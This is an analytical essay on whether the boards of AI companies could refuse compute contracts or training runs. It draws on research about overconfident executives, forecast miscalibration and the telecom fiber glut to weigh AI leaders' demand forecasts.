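Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. If its directors refused to pay for a data center, he could replace them at the next election, and they know this when they vote. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the share sale concentrated power in Musk, its chief executive. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Ya Libnan, contrasts this with Anthropic, where Amodei needs at least three other founders' support to direct the Class F vote.

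Founders argue that this control lets them make long-term investments that impatient shareholders would block, and some evidence supports them. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are already eager to buy, so the difference may reflect which companies get founder control rather than how founders use it.

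Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Investors worried about AI spending could put forward a proposal and vote for it, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg either.

### Refusing a contract or a training run

A majority of directors at any of these companies could probably refuse a compute contract or order executives to stop a training run. The companies differ in what the chief executive could do next.

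| Company | Who controls the board's election | How a chief executive could get around a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | Persuade the foundation to replace the directors or overrule them |
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | Persuade the trust to change its directors, or win over enough founders and employees to overrule the trust |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Elect new directors |
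| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Use his control of the board |

A refusal would therefore have the best chance of lasting at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the chief executive alone can't replace the directors. OpenAI's foundation has the clearer authority, because it controls every board seat and no founder has a special vote. Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company, because its trustees have no financial stake and the founders can't vote on its four directors. At either company, the directors would also have to be willing to risk losing the chief executive and much of the staff.

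There is no public record of a board at any of the four companies refusing a major compute contract or training run against the chief executive's wishes. OpenAI's directors had reportedly begun to question its data-center deals by April 2026, but by July the company was planning to spend even more. The directors may have improved the terms or stopped a deal that never became public. Executives may also drop a proposal once they sense that directors will reject it, so there would be no vote to report.

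Most documented refusals of computing power came from executives. Jason Zander at Microsoft, for example, worked out the costs of OpenAI's Dota 2 proposal before rejecting it. A director who first sees a contract when it is ready to sign would need similar figures, and enough time to question them, to refuse it for reasons beyond instinct.

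## Research on overconfident executives and technology bets

A director who questions a compute contract is often questioning the chief executive's forecast of demand. Economists have studied how reliable such forecasts are, using thousands of predictions and decades of company accounts. They have found that executives are often more confident than their results justify, but that companies run by overconfident chief executives sometimes produce more inventions. The data in the main studies end by 2012, so they cover none of the decisions to scale today's AI models. A board could use this research to decide what to check, but not to determine whether Sam Altman or Dario Amodei is overconfident.

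### Overestimation and miscalibration

Overconfidence can mean either overestimation or miscalibration. Executives who overestimate expect better results than the evidence supports, usually because they think too highly of their own abilities. Miscalibrated executives give ranges that are too narrow, even if the middle of the range is right. Suppose a company's revenue could plausibly be from $62 billion to $1 trillion, with $250 billion in the middle. An executive who expects $500 billion is overestimating, while one who expects $250 billion and is nearly certain it will be between $200 billion and $300 billion is miscalibrated.

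The best evidence on miscalibration comes from *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked senior finance executives to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each executive gave a range that they judged the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding. The return should therefore have landed inside the range 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts. Even in the calmest quarters, the figure was 59%.

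The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but the middle 80% of past annual returns covered 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve, a range that narrow would contain the result only about 34% of the time even if its center were exactly right, so narrowness alone is enough to explain the misses. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found that finance chiefs' central forecasts were unbiased on average. After a miss, the executives widened their next ranges considerably, but still not enough.

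Executives who gave narrow ranges when forecasting the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Companies whose finance chiefs were more miscalibrated invested somewhat more. An increase of one standard deviation in miscalibration about ten-year returns was associated with extra investment of 0.6% of the company's assets, compared with average investment of 8.7% of assets. Ben-David and colleagues could not show that miscalibration caused the extra spending. Usually, only 5% to 8% of the executives they contacted replied.

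A narrow range could do far more damage to a company that buys compute years ahead. Amodei says Anthropic plans around roughly the 10th percentile. In the revenue example, the true 10th percentile is $62 billion, a quarter of the middle figure. An executive with the same middle figure but a range only a third as wide, measured in multiples, would put the 10th percentile at about $157 billion. If the company took on a compute bill of that size, its revenue would fall short of the bill about one time in three instead of one time in ten. Directors who checked only the middle figure would miss the error.

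### What stock options reveal

Chief executives seldom publish forecast ranges, so to measure overconfidence the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked at how executives handled their own money. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) explains the method. A company often pays its chief executive partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant. The options usually last ten years and are fully vested after about four, which means the executive can then use all of them.

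Suppose an executive has options to buy shares at the grant price of $100, and the shares now trade at $167. The executive can buy at $100, sell at once and keep $67 a share. If the executive waits and the price falls back to $100, the options pay nothing. Executives can't sell their options or legally protect the options' value by betting against the company's shares. Most executives also depend on the company for their salary, reputation and other wealth. A cautious executive should therefore take the money and invest it elsewhere.

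Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they still held an option five years before it expired, even though the share price was at least 67% above the exercise price. The 67% cutoff comes from a model of a risk-averse executive with two-thirds of their wealth in the company's stock.

Executives might also wait because they have inside information, but then waiting should have earned them more. Malmendier and Tate found that these executives earned no more than they would have by cashing in and buying the S&P 500. The researchers also considered taxes, procrastination, pressure from the board and a taste for risk. They favored overconfidence mainly because the same executives were also unusual in making acquisitions that destroyed value and in how heavily their investment depended on the company's cash. Someone who thinks the market undervalues the company will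 dislike raising outside money, which would explain why cash mattered so much. Procrastination and tax planning don't explain either habit well, and an executive who merely liked risk would have no special reason to avoid outside investors.

Despite these tests, the measure may partly identify executives whose companies were already doing well, because an executive can qualify as overconfident only if the company's shares have risen a lot. Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for stock returns, as Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh did in the regressions they describe in *Internet Appendix for "Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?"*.

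Some researchers also measure overconfidence by counting how often newspapers call an executive "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious" or "frugal". *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023), a study of technology companies, found a correlation of only 0.09 between this measure and the one based on options, so the two mostly identify different people. Kraft and colleagues got similar results with both, which makes their findings more credible but leaves some doubt about what either measures.

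### Overconfidence and invention

Galasso and Simcoe use a simple model to explain why an overconfident chief executive might innovate more. Trying a new technology reveals how talented the executive is, so success raises their future pay and failure may get them fired. Suppose talented executives succeed half the time and untalented ones a quarter of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. An executive who sees a 50% chance that they are talented expects to succeed 37.5% of the time, while one who is 70% sure of being talented expects to succeed 42.5% of the time.

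If pay is 66.7 after success, 45 after failure and 50 for doing nothing, the modest executive will accept a personal cost of up to 3.1 to try the technology, and the overconfident one up to 4.2. The model also predicts a larger difference between them in more competitive industries, where untalented executives are less likely to succeed and success is therefore stronger evidence of ability.

To test the model, Galasso and Simcoe studied 290 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They counted each company's patents and weighted them by how often later patents cited them. When an overconfident chief executive arrived, this measure rose by 25% to 35%. Part of the increase came from spending about 18% more on research, but overconfident executives also got more from each dollar. The increase was larger in competitive industries, as the model predicts, and when the chief executive was also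 chairman and president.

Innovative companies might prefer to hire overconfident people. To check this, Galasso and Simcoe looked at 28 companies where an overconfident chief executive replaced one who was not. Citation-weighted patents rose 55% more at these companies than at those whose new chief executive was not overconfident. The unweighted number of patents rose only 17% more, a difference that could be due to chance. The companies that got overconfident leaders may also have been improving faster beforehand, although the estimated difference in trends was too uncertain to show this. These results make it more likely that overconfident chief executives increase innovation, but they don't rule out the hiring explanation.

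The benefit also seems to depend on the industry. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, studied 1993 to 2003 and again found that overconfident chief executives got more patents and citations from a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. The result held when they excluded chief executives with short tenures, which is further evidence against the hiring explanation. A 2010 version of the paper also reported that overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, return on assets or market value relative to assets.

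Overconfidence had worse results when executives bought other companies. Malmendier and Tate found that investors reacted more negatively to acquisitions by overconfident chief executives. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that boldness can help a company with risky research that a cautious manager would avoid, but in acquisitions leads executives to overestimate how well they can run a larger business.

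AI companies use part of the capacity in a compute contract for experiments, where the patent studies suggest that some overconfidence could be useful. The rest serves customers, and buying too much of it is more like building a factory that nobody needs. An overconfident sales forecast can also give researchers more computing power by accident, as in Amodei's toy model, where unsold capacity goes to research. The company might then make important discoveries and still be unable to pay for the chips. Galasso and Simcoe point out that innovation also benefits others, so society could gain from a bet even if it ruined the investors.

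### How boards change the results

Kraft and colleagues studied 331 American high-tech companies from 1995 to 2006 to find out when overconfident chief executives produce breakthroughs, defined as the most-cited 1% of patents. The companies averaged 3.9 breakthroughs per 100 patents. Overconfidence alone had no clear effect on this rate, but its effect depended on whether the board had expertise and power.

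Directors counted as having expertise if they had served on other companies' boards while those companies produced breakthroughs. Boards scored higher when this experience came from a wider range of industries. The researchers measured a board's power by the share of outside directors, whether someone other than the chief executive chaired the board, and how the directors' tenure and shareholdings compared with the chief executive's.

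The estimated rate rose to 8.3 breakthroughs per 100 patents when an overconfident chief executive had a board with both expertise and power. The paper reports this as a 128% increase, but its figures give 113%. The estimate fell to 1.0 when the board was powerful but lacked expertise. Boards with neither expertise nor power had no clear effect.

Kraft and colleagues explain that overconfident executives tend to ignore directors who can't stop them. Powerful directors who don't understand a project can stop it, but they may reject good ideas along with bad ones. Their explanation is plausible, but companies don't choose their boards at random, and an ambitious research company may attract more experienced directors. The rates of 8.3 and 1.0 are also estimates from a statistical model, calculated by adding the effect of overconfidence to the overall average, rather than counts of what particular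 groups of companies achieved.

The study's measure of expertise also applies only loosely to AI. A director who had overseen breakthroughs in medicine and aerospace would score well, while an AI researcher who had never sat on another company's board would add nothing to the score. The study therefore supports appointing directors who have seen risky research succeed elsewhere, but it did not test whether they need to understand scaling laws.

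Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, studied the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after Enron and other corporate scandals. By their account, the law required companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. It applied regardless of how confident a company's chief executive was, so the researchers could compare overconfident executives with others before and after it passed.

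Before the law, overconfident chief executives spent more on buildings and equipment than others in their industries. Afterward, the excess fell by about three-quarters, or by about 63% with controls for lasting differences between companies. Their companies also took less risk, and their operating profits and market values rose relative to their assets. This suggests that some of the earlier spending was wasteful.

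The stock market had crashed shortly before the law passed, and the crash alone could have made overconfident executives more careful. But Banerjee and colleagues found no such changes at companies that had met the law's requirements before 2002, even though those companies went through the same crash. That makes the board explanation more convincing, unless those companies differed in some other important way.

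The two studies' findings about powerful boards can both be true because the studies measure different results. An independent board can raise profits by refusing unnecessary buildings even if its members know little about the technology. It needs more knowledge to judge an unusual research project, because good and bad projects can look equally strange at first. Directors of an AI company might therefore be better at questioning the size of a data-center contract than at deciding which training method should get the chips.

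Guo, Huang and Lu found that companies with overconfident directors tended to innovate more, mainly in innovative industries and where the chief executive was also overconfident. More innovation does not necessarily mean better investment, and a board that shares the chief executive's optimism is unlikely to question a demand forecast.

### Internet traffic and the fiber glut

In the late 1990s, much of the telecommunications industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *Internet growth*, written around 2001, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, compared this claim with the available data. He found that traffic had grown that fast only briefly in 1995 and 1996, and had roughly doubled each year before and after that.

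The difference compounds quickly. The table shows how much traffic a company would expect under each growth rate.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 158 times | 4 times | 39 times |
| 3 | 1,978 times | 8 times | 247 times |

Odlyzko showed that simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold a year, or about 17 million times in the six years from the end of 1994. Traffic on that scale would have required each of 500 million users to send or receive about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people then had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

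The 100-day figure seems to have started as a claim about the growth of one company's network. In *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko pointed to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. The paper attributed the figure to UUNET, a large internet carrier, and cited another company's report that credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. In a message three days later, Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. Other people repeated the figure as the growth rate of internet use as a whole.

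Executives then used the claim to justify more building. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He cited this as proof that the U.S. supply of fiber-optic cable could not meet demand within the next few years. Crowe may have believed the figure, but he had little reason to check it, because Level 3 sold network capacity and would have profited greatly from a shortage.

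Telecommunications companies spent more than $100 billion on fiber between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, gives about $2 trillion for 1995 to 2000 and adds that companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber by 2002. The longer period can't account for a gap that large, and the higher figure may include other telecommunications spending. In slides titled *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko concluded that there was a fiber glut that would take a long time to absorb. The false claim about the internet's growth rate probably encouraged the overbuilding, but he did not measure by how much. Investors at the time were also eager to fund almost anything connected with the internet.

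Forecasts of AI demand resemble the forecast of 100-day doubling in some respects. In both cases the early growth was real, but it was unclear how long it would last. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 its annual growth rate was less than fivefold. Anyone who had extended the earlier rate would have ordered far too much compute. Amodei deliberately ordered less than that rate implied, a precaution that the believers in 100-day doubling apparently did not take.

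AI companies also sometimes treat growth in capacity as evidence of demand, as Sarah Friar did when she argued that more compute would have brought OpenAI revenue faster. Odlyzko gives a counterexample from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, whose link to the United States was badly congested in late 1998. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity, traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual pace of about 88% a year. A shortage is evidence that customers want more than they have, but not that they will use all the capacity a company builds next.

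The comparison is weaker in other respects. Most internet carriers kept their traffic figures private, so few people could check the 100-day claim. Anthropic has published its revenue in its share-sale filing, and revenue is better evidence of demand than traffic because customers have paid it. Anthropic also ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026 and paid high prices for more, whereas much of the new fiber carried no traffic. Alderson argues that the telecommunications comparison fails because the economics are completely different.

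Overbuilding is also more dangerous in AI than in fiber because AI chips lose value much faster as better ones appear. Fiber can remain useful for decades, so a company that buys it cheaply from a bankrupt owner can wait for traffic to grow. If demand for AI arrived five years late, the data-center buildings and power connections would still be useful, but many of the chips would be out of date.

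### Applying the research to AI leaders

The standard measures of overconfidence are hard to apply to the people who run AI companies. The studies compare hundreds of executives, while only a handful of people decide how much compute the leading AI companies buy. A tendency that raises patents by 30% on average could easily be absent in any one of these people.

The stock-option test works particularly badly for founders. It requires a public share price, but Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, and OpenAI was still preparing its own sale. Founders also tend to own shares directly and may keep them for reasons that have little to do with expected returns. For example, Mark Zuckerberg would lose votes at Meta if he sold enough of his shares. Anthropic's founders have a separate source of voting power and have pledged to give away most of their equity, so whether they keep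 or donate their shares is not strong evidence of what they forecast.

Survivorship bias makes it even harder to judge whether confidence has helped. Suppose 100 founders each bet their company on a new technology with a 20% chance of success, while another 100 play safe and stay small. About 20 of the bets succeed, and those companies come to dominate the industry. Someone who studied only the dominant companies would conclude that bold bets work, because they wouldn't see the 80 that failed. The successful founders might draw the same conclusion from their own experience. Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei all lead companies whose earlier bets succeeded, which is evidence of some skill but weaker evidence than it seems.

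The outcomes of the current bets are also unknown. Galasso and Simcoe could count the citations that patents had received over many years, but Anthropic's obligations run to 2045, and most of the capacity it has ordered is not yet in use. Whether a very high forecast is overconfident depends on the evidence available at the time, so one that comes true may still have been reckless.

The forecasting errors made public so far went in both directions. OpenAI expected little demand for ChatGPT and was overwhelmed, and Anthropic bought too little long-term compute for 2026. But OpenAI also reportedly missed its targets for users and revenue, and in August 2026 IEEE ComSoc listed a Business Insider headline in which Altman said the economy was adapting to AI more slowly than he had expected. This pattern looks more like forecast ranges that were too narrow than a consistent overestimate of demand,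 although four cases are far too few to settle the matter.

Surveys show that people inside the AI industry expect much faster progress than people outside it. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, reported that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

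The employees see unreleased models and may know more than the public, so this gap doesn't show that they are biased. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many employees own shares that would gain value if they were right. An executive who asked only colleagues whether a forecast was reasonable would hear far more agreement than one who asked the public.

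Experts outside the companies are also more cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In February, Amodei's hunch was that AI able to do any work people do on a computer, at the level of a Nobel Prize winner, was one to three years away.

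The difference between the two definitions is too small to explain a gap of about 20 years. At least one side must be badly wrong about the timing, and we can't tell which from the surveys. The panel had less access to the newest models, and it answered before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But superforecasters have predicted other things accurately, and their forecasts aren't influenced by a need to raise money for data centers.

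A board could learn more by testing its own executives. It could ask each of them for 80% ranges on 20 quantities that will be known within a year, such as quarterly revenue, the price of short-term compute, benchmark scores and the opening dates of data centers. An answer is right if the outcome falls within the range. A well-calibrated executive would get about 16 right, while someone as miscalibrated as the finance chiefs in the American survey would get about seven. If the outcomes are independent, a well-calibrated executive would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time. But a single surge or slump in AI demand could affect many of the outcomes at once, so the board would need to repeat the test over several years.
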